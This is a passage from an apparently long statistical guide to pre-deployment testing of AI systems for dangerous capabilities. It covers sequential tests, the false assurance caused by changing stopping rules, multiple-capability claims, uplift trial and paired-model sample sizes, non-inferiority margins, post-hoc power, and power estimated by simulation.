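This likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. With an alpha of 0.05 and a planned power of 0.8, Wald's approximate rule is to clear the model when the ratio reaches 16 (0.8/0.05) and to withhold clearance when it falls to about 0.21 (0.2/0.95). Testing continues while the ratio is between these limits.

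Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each failure adds 0.00905 to the logarithm of the ratio, which has to reach 2.773, so 307 failures in a row are enough to clear the model. A success subtracts 2.303, and it takes about 254 more failures to make that up. A success within the first 83 trials pushes the ratio below the lower limit and ends the test. If the only success comes later, the evaluator needs 561 failures in total to clear the model.

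Adding up the possible sequences of results shows that a model with a success rate of 0.1 percent passes 89 percent of the time. The test takes about 333 trials on average, including tests the model fails, which is about 30 percent fewer than the 473 trials in the smallest fixed test with at least 80 percent power. A model at the 1 percent threshold needs about 140 trials on average, because early successes usually end the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential testing reduces the number of trials by up to 40 percent on average when the capability is absent. However, an evaluator cannot know the number of trials in advance, since a model with a few well-spaced successes could need more than 1,000.

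Wald's limits are approximations, and here a model with a true rate of 1 percent would pass slightly too often, about 5.5 percent of the time. The evaluator can fix this by waiting until the ratio reaches 20, which takes 332 straight failures and keeps power at about 89 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent or more, the expected value of the ratio never rises above its starting value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

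An evaluator who does not want to guess how far below the threshold the model's success rate is can average the likelihood ratio over all rates between 0 and 1 percent, instead of using a single alternative of 0.1 percent. Reaching the same limit of 20 then takes 449 straight failures, 117 more than with the single alternative.

Both methods need far fewer trials than a Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of times the evaluator looks at the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares its own method with a bound that uses this correction, in simulated evaluations of 3,000 steps. With 3,000 looks at a run of failures, the correction would change the rule of three into a rule of eleven, so ruling out a rate of 1 percent would take 1,095 trials.

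A stable observed success rate is not a good reason to stop testing when every trial has failed, because the rate has been zero since the first trial. Chang proposes stopping only when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, its uncertainty is small, and it has barely changed since the last trial. For independent trials that either succeed or fail, the third condition adds no protection, because the count of successes already contains all the relevant information.

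### Changing the rule after a success

Checking results as they arrive does not invalidate the guarantee. An evaluator using the 299-trial rule can stop and withhold clearance at the first success, because later trials could not change the outcome. The guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator responds to a success by changing the rule.

Suppose an evaluator plans 299 trials with no successes allowed, sees one, and decides to continue to 473 trials with one allowed. Each rule alone limits the probability of false assurance to 5 percent, but using the second as a fallback gives a model at the threshold, a true success rate of 1 percent, another chance to pass. The combined probability of false assurance is 7.6 percent, and it rises to 10.7 percent if the evaluator is also willing to extend the test to 628 and then 773 trials. Restarting from zero is worse, because an evaluator who abandons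 each run after a success and tries up to five runs of 299 has a 22 percent chance of getting a run with no successes from the same model.

Dismissing a success as a fluke has a similar effect. An evaluator who would discount one success in 299 trials is using a rule that allows one, and a model at the threshold passes that rule 20 percent of the time. Lucky successes are part of the success rate that the trials are meant to measure.

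Evaluators sometimes have good reason to exclude a result, for example because the answer was visible in the model's files or the scoring program malfunctioned. They should write down the grounds for exclusion before testing and apply them to failures as well as successes. If they investigate only the successes, they will find only the errors that make the model look more capable than it is.

A cautiously high estimate of the scoring error rate can also make a real success too easy to dismiss. Smith, Winkler and Fryback's *The First Positive* (2000) analyses the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives in a screening programme. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.7 percent chance that she had the disorder. In their later article, Winkler and colleagues used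 a prior informed by medical experts and took the average false-positive rate instead of the upper bound, which gave 5.3 percent.

The same calculation applies to an automated scorer. Suppose a scorer has accepted none of 1,000 answers that experts know to be failures, the scorer never misses a real success, and the model really succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If the scorer then accepts an answer, the chance that the success is real is 3 percent using the rule of three for the scorer's error rate, or 9 percent using the average error rate under a uniform prior. Neither figure justifies discarding the answer when an expert could read it.

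### Testing for several capabilities

Evaluators usually test for more than one dangerous capability. The number of trials needed for each capability depends on whether they want to make a separate claim about each one or a single claim about all of them.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten capabilities with 299 trials each and reports that every capability with no successes is below 1 percent. If all ten true rates are exactly 1 percent and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by ten, which limits this chance to 5 percent whether or not the tests are independent. Each capability then needs 528 straight failures. With 100 capabilities, the requirement rises only to 757 each.

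An evaluator can claim that all ten capabilities have success rates below 1 percent without correcting for multiple tests, provided they make the claim only when every test passes at an alpha of 0.05. If the claim is false, at least one capability has a success rate of 1 percent or more. The test for that capability passes at most 5 percent of the time, so all ten tests pass together at most 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. If eight tests pass and two fail, the evaluator cannot report the eight passes without a correction, because they would be separate claims.

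The joint claim is hard to support even when every capability is rare. If all ten capabilities have a true rate of 0.1 percent, each has a 74 percent chance of producing no successes in 299 trials, but the chance that all ten do so is only 5 percent. Allowing some successes helps much more here than with one capability.

| Successes allowed per capability | Trials per capability | Chance that all ten pass at a true rate of 0.1% |
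|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 42% |
| 2 | 628 | 77% |
| 3 | 773 | 92% |

If all ten tests end without a success, the evaluator can treat one attempt at each of the ten tasks as a single round. None of the 299 rounds contained a success, so the upper bound on the chance of any success in a round is 1 percent. Adding the ten tasks' separate 1 percent bounds would give a looser bound of 10 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this compounding of pessimism among the shortcomings of the rule of three.

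Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes's test, which compares the smallest *p*-value with alpha/*m*, the next smallest with 2 × alpha/*m*, and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. On its own, a significant result only shows that at least one capability is below its threshold. The others could all be at or above theirs. Statisticians can use Simes's test to build procedures for making separate claims about each capability. These often need less evidence than Bonferroni, but they rely on assumptions about how the tests are related.

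The advice on corrections reverses when the null hypothesis is "no difference". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers studies of whether AI helps people do harm, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks and recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected *p*-values. A correction lowers alpha, which makes false assurance more likely in those studies but less likely in a test against a threshold rate.

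All these methods assume the evaluator can list the capabilities before testing. Evaluators may also want to know about kinds of failure that nobody has listed. Suppose every session with a model ends in one of 1,000 equally likely kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.1 percent. After 299 sessions, an upper bound of 1 percent on the probability of each unseen kind would be correct. Yet on average 74 percent of the kinds would not have appeared, so the next session would have a 74 percent chance of producing a new one.

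*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) bounds only the probability of the most common kind of event not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* bounds the combined probability of all the unseen kinds, with a guarantee that holds however often the evaluator checks the results. The paper tests this bound in 1,000 simulations, each of which draws 3,000 sessions at random from a set of 4,961. Because the researchers know the full set, they can calculate the true combined probability after each draw and see whether the bound ever falls below it.

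## How many subjects or tasks are needed to compare two groups

Evaluators often want to know whether an AI system adds to what was already possible. In an uplift trial, such as a 2025 trial of novices doing biology laboratory work, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how often each group succeeds. Evaluators also compare two models, often an old one and its successor, by giving both the same tasks. In both designs, the number of people or tasks needed depends mainly on the success rates and the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect.

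### Differences, ratios and odds

Suppose people succeed with probability *p*1 without the system and *p*2 with it. The risk difference is *p*2 − *p*1 and the risk ratio is *p*2/*p*1, where "risk" simply means the probability of success. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is

[*p*2/(1 − *p*2)] / [*p*1/(1 − *p*1)].

| Without the system | With the system | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
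|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 3 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 90% | 60 points | 3 | 21 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If an AI system raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, its developer could truthfully report an increase of 0.2 percentage points, and a critic could truthfully say that the rate tripled. Judging the danger also requires knowing how many people will try, because the same rise adds an average of one success among 500 people and 10,000 among five million.

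The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare in both groups, because the probability of failure is then close to 1 in each. At higher success rates the two ratios can differ widely, and a reader could easily take an odds ratio of 21 to mean that success had become 21 times as likely when it had only tripled.

Both ratios have a denominator of zero if nobody in the control group succeeds. The observed risk ratio is then infinite whether the other group had one success or 40, and undefined if it had none. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing the number of successes and trials in each group, which lets readers calculate any of the three measures.

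### The number of trials in each group

With *n* independent trials in each group, the observed difference in success rates varies around the true difference with a standard error of

√([*p*1(1 − *p*1) + *p*2(1 − *p*2)]/*n*).

In a one-sided test at an alpha of 5 percent, the observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that, or about 2.49 in total. Solving for *n* gives

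*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × [*p*1(1 − *p*1) + *p*2(1 − *p*2)] / (*p*2 − *p*1)²,

where *z*α is 1.645 and *z*β is 0.842, so the first term is 6.18.

| Success rates compared | Trials per group | Expected successes, both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 155 | 47 |
| 5% and 10% | 341 | 51 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,824 | 55 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3,679 | 55 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 18,517 | 56 |

Each row compares success rates that differ by a factor of two, and each comparison requires roughly 50 successes. When a capability is rare, failures are common and provide little information about which group is better, so the evaluator has to run enough trials to collect those successes. The required number of trials is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference between the two rates. If both rates fall tenfold, the variance falls about tenfold and the squared difference falls a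 hundredfold, so the evaluator needs about ten times as many trials.

Low rates make two groups harder to compare only when the evaluator wants to detect a given ratio between the rates, rather than a given absolute difference. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes 155 trials per group when the rates are 10 and 20 percent, but 303 when they are 40 and 50 percent, because results vary more at those rates. Rare capabilities need large studies because the differences that matter are small in absolute terms. Detecting the rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent would take 6,168 people per group, even though the rate triples. Detecting a halving of a 1 percent harmful-output rate, as in Kaur's example, takes about seven times the 520 prompts in AdvBench.

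The number of people researchers can recruit and supervise usually limits the size of an uplift trial, so the evaluator can fix *n* and solve for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that the design detects with the stated power. With 100 people per group and a control group that succeeds 5 percent of the time, the minimum detectable effect is an increase to about 15.5 percent. The trial would miss a doubling to 10 percent more than half the time.

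A two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, needs about 27 percent more trials than a one-sided test. Evaluators who are worried only about uplift can use a one-sided test if they choose it in advance. They can also reconsider the conventional error rates. Because the formula adds *z*α and *z*β, a test with 341 people per group that has 80 percent power at an alpha of 5 percent would have 95 percent power at an alpha of 20 percent. The higher alpha produces four times as many false alarms but cuts the chance of missing a real doubling from 20 percent to 5 percent, which may be better when a missed capability could do serious harm.

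### Fisher's exact test when successes are few

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when the groups have few successes. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by treating the total number of successes as fixed. Its *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would divide those successes between the groups at least as unevenly as observed.

Agresti (2001), in *Exact inference for categorical data*, gives an example with eight subjects, four in each group, and four successes in total. If three of the four successes fall in the treatment group, the one-sided *p*-value is 0.243. If all four do, it is 0.014. No result has a *p*-value between these, so a test at a nominal alpha of 5 percent rejects the null hypothesis only when all four successes fall in the treatment group. This makes the test conservative, with a real type I error rate of 1.4 percent.

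The gap between the nominal and real error rates grows when successes are rare. Suppose two models each have a true success rate of 2 percent and the evaluator runs 50 trials on each. Together, the models usually produce fewer than five successes, too few for any split between them to be statistically significant. False positives occur in only about 0.12 percent of such studies.

Fisher's test is conservative, which means it guards against declaring a difference that does not exist. This makes it more likely to miss a real difference, which is usually the greater worry for an evaluator looking for a dangerous capability. To keep 80 percent power with Fisher's test, the evaluator needs about 174 trials per group instead of 155 to compare 10 with 20 percent, and about 2,019 instead of 1,824 to compare 1 with 2 percent.

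Agresti regards an adjustment called the mid-*p*-value as a reasonable compromise. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of more extreme results. With 50 trials per model, four successes against none has an ordinary *p*-value of 0.059 and a mid-*p*-value of 0.029. Using the mid-*p*-value therefore raises the chance of finding a significant difference between an old model that never succeeds and a new one with a true rate of 6 percent from 18 to 35 percent. The mid-*p* test does not guarantee its error rate, but in the example of two models at 2 percent, its false alarm rate is only about 0.7 percent.

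Another option is an unconditional test, such as Barnard's, which does not fix the total number of successes. It calculates the *p*-value for every success rate the two groups might share and reports the highest. This still keeps the false positive rate at or below alpha, and modern computers can do the calculation quickly. *A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* compared the power of five tests by working through every possible table of results. Fisher's test was the least powerful and Barnard's the second least. However, power alone should not decide the choice, because tests based on large-sample approximations can exceed their stated alpha when counts are low.

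Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference between two groups' success rates. The calculation gives each rate a uniform prior, updates it with the group's results, draws many pairs of rates from the updated distributions, and uses percentiles of the differences as the interval's bounds. This works even when neither group has a success. After 50 failures and no successes in each group, the 95 percent upper bound on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points.

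### Two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task. Some tasks are hard for both models and others easy for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends basing the standard error on these differences:

SE = √(Var(*s*A − *s*B)/*n*),

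where *s*A and *s*B are the two models' scores on a question and *n* is the number of questions. The variance of the difference is Var(*s*A) + Var(*s*B) − 2Cov(*s*A, *s*B), so the comparison becomes more precise as the scores become more strongly correlated. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. The evaluator gets this improvement without running any more trials.

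Miller divides the remaining variance into two parts to calculate the number of questions needed. One part, ω², measures how much the difference between the models' expected scores varies from question to question. The other comes from randomness in each model's answers to the same question, with average variances σ²A and σ²B, and asking each question several times reduces it. If the models answer each question *K*A and *K*B times, the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ is

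*n* = (*z*α/2 + *z*β)² × (ω² + σ²A/*K*A + σ²B/*K*B) / δ².

The subscript α/2 indicates a two-sided test, for which the *z* values at 5 percent alpha and 80 percent power add up to 2.80. If ω² is 1/9 and the answers have no randomness, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (*z*α/2 + *z*β) × √((ω² + σ²A/*K*A + σ²B/*K*B)/*n*).

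Miller applies this to 198 questions, with ω² again at 1/9 and each σ² at 1/6. Asking every question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 percentage points to under 8. Further repetition helps little, because even unlimited answers per question would leave it at 6.6 points, and getting below that requires more questions.

These examples assume that question difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, which is unlike a set of dangerous tasks that models nearly always fail. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a version for tasks scored as success or failure. It replaces the bracketed variance in the two-group formula with

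*p*1(1 − *p*1) + *p*2(1 − *p*2) − 2ρ√(*p*1(1 − *p*1)*p*2(1 − *p*2)),

where ρ is the correlation between the models' results on the same task. At a correlation of zero, this is the two-group formula again. In a one-sided test of 1 percent against 2 percent, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the requirement from 1,824 tasks to 963.

The correlation in this case is at most 0.70, which it reaches when the new model succeeds at everything the old model could do and at a further 1 percent of tasks. The formula then gives a sample size of 613 tasks, and the models would disagree on only about six of them. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only these disagreements and checks whether they favour one model more often than 50:50 chance would produce. Five disagreements that all favour the new model have a one-sided *p*-value of 1/32, or 0.031, while four have a *p*-value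 of 0.063. An exact version of the test therefore needs at least five disagreements to reach significance, and an 80 percent chance of getting them requires about 670 tasks.

The precision of a paired comparison depends on the number of tasks and how often the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the minimum detectable effect as 2.80√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of tasks on which the models disagree and *n* is the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is 4.4 percentage points if the models disagree on 25 percent of them and 1.8 points if they disagree on 4 percent.

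Pairing does not help if the evaluator runs each model 1,000 times on a single task, because no run of one model corresponds to a particular run of the other. The evaluator should use the two-group formula in this case. Pairing also helps little when rare successes come from luck on tasks of similar difficulty, because the models tend to succeed on different tasks.

Later work has mostly tested and extended Miller's approach. Kotawala compared five open models on four benchmarks and found that a paired calculation typically required less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. On three real pairs of models, the sample sizes from Kotawala's formula gave 80 to 83 percent power, against a target of 80. Kotawala describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, although Miller derives it for a paired analysis.

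Kotawala also identifies an easy mistake. Popular calculators such as G*Power report the number of trials per group for an unpaired test, and a user might multiply this by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. In an example comparing accuracies of 65 and 60 percent with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028, because the calculators' convention leaves out a factor of two that the paired formula needs.

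Small benchmarks need different methods. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that, with few questions, none of the non-Bayesian intervals they tried for paired data contained the true difference as often as it should have. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation along with the two success rates. For significance tests, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* advises against the exact version of McNemar's test in any situation, because its real error rate was often half the nominal rate or less. The mid-*p* version never exceeded the nominal rate in the 9,595 scenarios examined.

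*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's estimates to more than two models, including the clustered standard errors needed when questions are related. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for paired tests and for power calculations by formula or simulation. Most of this work is about ranking models on benchmarks where they often succeed, so evaluators of rare capabilities should check the approximations against an exact calculation, as with the 613 and 670 tasks above.

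### Showing that an effect is smaller than a margin

To argue that a system provides no meaningful uplift, the evaluator makes uplift of at least the chosen margin the null hypothesis, as clinical researchers do in equivalence trials. The evaluator rejects this hypothesis if the upper confidence bound on the risk difference is below the margin. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, describe the two-sided version, an equivalence test. At an alpha of 5 percent, it requires a 90 percent confidence interval to lie entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. An evaluator concerned only with uplift can ignore the lower limit. Medical researchers call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

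The number of trials per group is

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × [*p*1(1 − *p*1) + *p*2(1 − *p*2)] / (margin − true difference)².

If both groups succeed 5 percent of the time and the margin is 5 percentage points, the test needs 235 people per group. At that size, a system that provides no uplift has an 80 percent chance of passing, and one that provides exactly 5 points of uplift has about a 5 percent chance. An equivalence test with the same margin would need 326 per group, because the confidence interval has to fall between an upper and a lower limit.

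The conventional study of 341 people per group, designed to detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent, would miss that rise 20 percent of the time. It also needs more people than the margin test. If evaluators treated every non-significant result as a sign of safety, their risk of false assurance would be four times that of the margin test.

Showing that a system's uplift is below the margin takes more people if the system provides some uplift than if it provides none. If the system raises the success rate from 5 to 6 percent, the evaluator needs 402 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the uplift is below 5 percentage points. An evaluator who expects a small effect should therefore choose a sample size based on that effect, because a study sized for no effect will often be inconclusive.

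| Success rate in both groups | Margin | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 235 |
| 1% | 1 point | 1,225 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 points | 3,089 |

The margin has to suit the base rate. With a margin of 5 points and a base rate of 5 percent, any increase short of a doubling would count as acceptable. With the same margin and a base rate of 0.1 percent, a system that made people 50 times as likely to succeed would be acceptable. The formula would then give a sample size of only five people per group. All ten would almost certainly fail, and the normal interval would have zero width and appear to rule out any uplift, even though five failures out of five are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent.

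The evaluator can remedy this failure in two ways, by deriving the margin from the number of people likely to attempt the task and by using an interval that stays wide when there are no successes, such as the Bayesian one. Fisher's test cannot be adapted to a margin on the risk difference because, as Agresti notes, its method is exact only for the odds ratio.

### Power calculated after the results

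Researchers with a non-significant result sometimes calculate the study's power afterwards, assuming that the true effect equals the one they observed. They then argue that if this "observed power" was high, the null hypothesis is probably true. Hoenig and Heisey show that the calculation cannot support that argument, because observed power is the *p*-value in another form. For a one-sided test based on the normal distribution,

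observed power = 1 − Φ(*z*α − *Z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *Z* is the observed effect in standard errors. Since *Z* also determines the *p*-value, each *p*-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. At an alpha of 5 percent, a *p*-value of 0.05 always gives 50 percent, a *p*-value of 0.10 gives 36 percent and a *p*-value of 0.20 gives 21 percent. A non-significant result in such a test can never have high observed power.

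The argument from observed power also leads to the wrong conclusion when comparing two non-significant studies. The study with the higher observed power has the lower *p*-value, and so has stronger evidence of an effect, but the argument implies that it has stronger evidence of no effect.

Comparing an observed effect with a minimum detectable effect can be circular in the same way, though less obviously. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out that, for an effect already tested, this comparison restates the *p*-value. In a two-sided test with 80 percent power, an effect becomes significant at about 70 percent of the minimum detectable effect, so a result can be significant even if it is below the "minimum". Kotawala's main measure, the number of questions in a benchmark divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap,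 also restates the *p*-value. Kotawala acknowledges this for a single pair of models, but defends the measure as easier to interpret and to combine across many comparisons.

Power calculated for an effect size chosen in advance does not depend on the study's result, and it shows how likely the study was to detect an effect that mattered. An evaluator who reports that a study had 30 percent power to detect a doubling gives readers good reason to discount a non-significant result. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that the criticism of observed power does not apply to every power analysis done after data collection.

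Hoenig and Heisey object to interpreting a null result by the study's power to detect a chosen effect. In one of their examples, a study estimates an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, which is just short of significance in a two-sided test. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so it includes an effect of 4. But because the study had 97 percent power to detect an effect of that size, a reader relying on power might conclude that it is very unlikely.

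The disagreement is clearer when expressed as a likelihood ratio between an effect of 4 and no effect. Based only on the power and the non-significant result, the ratio is about 0.03, which is strong evidence against an effect of 4. It rises to 1 once we also know that the estimate was 2, halfway between the two. The first calculation is correct given the limited information it uses, but it leaves out most of the information in the data.

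The same problem affects attempts to show safety by combining a non-significant test with high power. Even a trivial difference becomes significant in a large enough study, so adding participants or tasks makes it harder to claim that the difference is negligible. With 10,000 people per group and success rates of 5 and 6 percent, the difference would be highly significant and the system would fail, even though the 90 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, far below a margin of 5 points. Evaluators should therefore choose the number of people or tasks by calculating power for a prespecified effect, publish that calculation with the result, and judge the size of the effect from the confidence interval.

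## Estimating power by simulation

A power formula works for a standard design, in which the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance, the trials are independent and the analysis is a well-understood test. Many evaluations are more complicated. An uplift trial may count participants as successful only if they complete several stages, and some participants leave before the end. The evaluator may plan to stop early if the results are clear, or use a hierarchical model, which estimates how much people or tasks differ from each other along with the effect of the AI system. In these cases, the evaluator can estimate power by simulating thousands of studies in which the effect is real, analysing each one as planned for the actual study, and calculating the share that detect the effect.

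These complications can raise or lower error rates. Suppose an evaluator runs a one-sided test at an alpha of 5 percent halfway through a study, and repeats it at the end if the first result was not significant. With no real effect, this produces a false positive about 8 percent of the time. When successes are few, Fisher's exact test has a false positive rate below alpha, which reduces power. No simple formula covers a study that combines repeated testing with Fisher's test.

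Simulation is not always necessary. The two-group formula still works when participants differ in skill, as long as each participant contributes one pass-or-fail result and the evaluator enters the correct average success rates. When a study has few possible outcomes, the evaluator can add up their exact probabilities, which is more accurate than simulation.

### The procedure

The evaluator specifies how the data would arise, including the size of the effect, and then simulates the planned study many times. Each simulation is a run, and *S* is the number of runs.

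```
for each sample size and each set of assumptions:
    rejections = 0
    repeat S times:
        draw a dataset from the assumed process
        run the planned analysis on the dataset
        if the analysis rejects the null hypothesis:
            add 1 to rejections
    power = rejections / S
```

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends this procedure to researchers in natural language processing. In its introductory example, 65 percent of people prefer one dialogue system to another. Each run simulates a sample of people who each have a 65 percent chance of preferring the better system, then tests whether the sample's preference differs significantly from 50:50. The result is significant in more than 80 percent of runs with 100 people, but in only about 30 percent of runs with 25.

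Low power was common in the field. On the three smallest test sets in GLUE, a popular collection of language benchmarks, the average reported improvement was smaller than the minimum detectable effect. One of these sets had 1,821 items and could reliably detect only improvements of about 1 percentage point or more, while the average reported improvement was 0.6 points.

The planned analysis determines how detailed the simulated data must be. To simulate studies in which people rate text, Card and colleagues had to assume seven values, including how much the raters and the texts vary. A simulation that treated all raters as identical could overestimate power. With realistic variation, the most common design (three raters per text and 100 texts) was underpowered unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator whose tasks vary in difficulty also has to simulate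 that variation, for example with a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each task.

More recent AI studies have used simulation for similarly complicated designs. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) used it to set a recruitment target of 250 clinicians, chosen to give enough power to detect a 10 percent fall in diagnostic accuracy when clinicians saw inaccurate AI predictions, and a recovery when the AI withheld some of those predictions. The protocol in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the simulation to reproduce the full testing schedule, the dependence between results and the correction for testing several hypotheses.

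"Rejection" can mean something other than finding a significant difference. An evaluator who wants to show that a model's success rate is below a threshold can count the runs whose results support that conclusion. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) uses no null hypothesis in its simulation and counts a run as successful if it recovers the correct ranking of systems closely enough.

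### Checking the simulation

The evaluator should also run the simulation with no effect. The share of rejections in that run is the false positive rate, which should be close to alpha or below it. If it is higher, the power estimate is misleading, because a test that rejects too easily will also detect real effects more often. *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) runs every case once with an effect and once without. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), which covers studies of observational data, runs a no-effect simulation before its main simulations and finds a false positive rate of 4.7 percent against a target of 5 percent.

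To run this check for a test against a threshold rate, the evaluator should set the model's true success rate exactly at the threshold, or the uplift exactly at the margin, rather than at "no effect". The share of runs that end in clearance is then the probability of false assurance.

Programming mistakes are easy to make and can look like real findings, so it is useful to test the code on a simple design for which the formula is reliable. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* does this for two models with accuracies of 85 and 87 percent on 4,724 items each. The formula gives 80.0 percent power, and 40,000 simulated comparisons give 80.2 percent. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a tutorial for medical statisticians, suggests first generating one very large dataset and checking that it has the intended properties. It also recommends setting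 the random number generator's seed (starting value) only once and recording the generator's state at each run, so that others can reproduce the results and the programmer can return to any run that failed.

Failed runs matter most when successes are rare. If the control group has 50 people and a success rate of 1 percent, about 61 percent of simulated control groups will contain no successes. In those runs, ordinary logistic regression, a common model for pass-or-fail results, cannot give a finite estimate of the odds ratio. An evaluator who discards them calculates power only for studies in which someone in the control group succeeded. The evaluator should instead decide what to do if the real analysis fails, such as switching to Fisher's test, and program the simulation to do the same.

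Some tests use simulation to find each *p*-value. Running such a test 1,000 times, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each *p*-value, would take a million calculations. *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods* avoids this by simulating 1,000 datasets with no effect to find the cut-off for significance, then checking another 1,000, simulated with an effect, against that cut-off.

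### A three-stage uplift trial

Suppose participants in an uplift trial have to pass three stages in order, and the evaluator counts only those who complete all three. Half the participants are strong and pass each stage with probability 0.6. The other half are weak and pass each stage with probability 0.2. Access to an AI system raises these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3.

Without the system, a strong participant completes all three stages with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, and a weak one with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The average is 11.2 percent. With the system, the figures are 34.3 and 2.7 percent, and the average is 18.5 percent.

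Averaging participants' pass probabilities before calculating completion rates makes those rates too low. The average participant passes each of the three stages with probability 0.4 without the system and 0.5 with it, and cubing these gives completion rates of 6.4 and 12.5 percent. But weak participants tend to fail early, so those who reach the later stages are stronger than average and pass them more often than this calculation assumes.

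| | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Pass stage 1 | 40% | 50% |
| Pass stage 2, among those who reach it | 50% | 58% |
| Pass stage 3, among those who reach it | 56% | 64% |
| Complete all three stages | 11.2% | 18.5% |

With 100 people per group and a one-sided alpha of 5 percent, the normal formula gives 43 percent power to detect the rise from 11.2 to 18.5 percent. Reaching 80 percent power would take 291 people per group. The incorrect completion rates give almost the same power, 44 percent, because their lower variance offsets the smaller difference between them. Using them would still misrepresent the danger, because the system would appear to nearly double the completion rate when it actually raises it by about two-thirds.

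To simulate the trial, the evaluator would randomly label each participant strong or weak, draw a pass or fail at each stage until the participant fails or finishes, and compare completions between the two groups. With the normal test and no dropout, the simulated power should be close to 43 percent. The simulation becomes useful when the evaluator replaces these simplifications with the real plan.

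Using Fisher's exact test would lower the power. Under the standard approximation for this test, a continuity correction, 100 people per group would give about 35 percent power, and 80 percent power would require about 320 per group. A simulation would not need the approximation because it would apply the test itself to each dataset.

The effect of dropout depends on who leaves and how the evaluator counts them. If 15 percent of each group leave for unrelated reasons and the evaluator counts them as failures, the completion rates fall to 9.5 and 15.7 percent, and the normal formula gives 38 percent power. If everyone who leaves would have failed, counting them as failures leaves the power at 43 percent.

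Excluding people who leave can be much worse. Suppose 20 struggling participants leave the control group and only five leave the AI group, perhaps because the system keeps people motivated, and all 25 would have failed. Among those who remain, the expected completion rates are 14.0 percent in the control group and 19.5 percent in the AI group. The apparent uplift shrinks from 7.3 to 5.5 percentage points, and power falls to about 25 percent. The opposite pattern of dropout can create false uplift. If the system had no effect but 20 struggling participants left the AI group and five left the control group, excluding them would raise the false positive rate to about 11 percent. Simulating the trial with no effect would reveal this problem before the trial began.

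Simulation also lets the evaluator compare different ways of measuring success. Counting how many stages each participant passes, instead of recording only whether they complete all three, would raise the power from 43 to about 52 percent. The evaluator would then need 215 people per group for 80 percent power. But a system that helped only with the first stage could also produce a significant result on this measure, so such a result would not by itself show that the system helps more people finish.

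Power this low also means that nearly every significant result would exaggerate the uplift, because the observed difference usually has to be at least 8 percentage points to be significant, and the true difference is 7.3. Card and colleagues extend their procedure to measure this exaggeration by recording the estimated effect in each run.

### How many runs are enough

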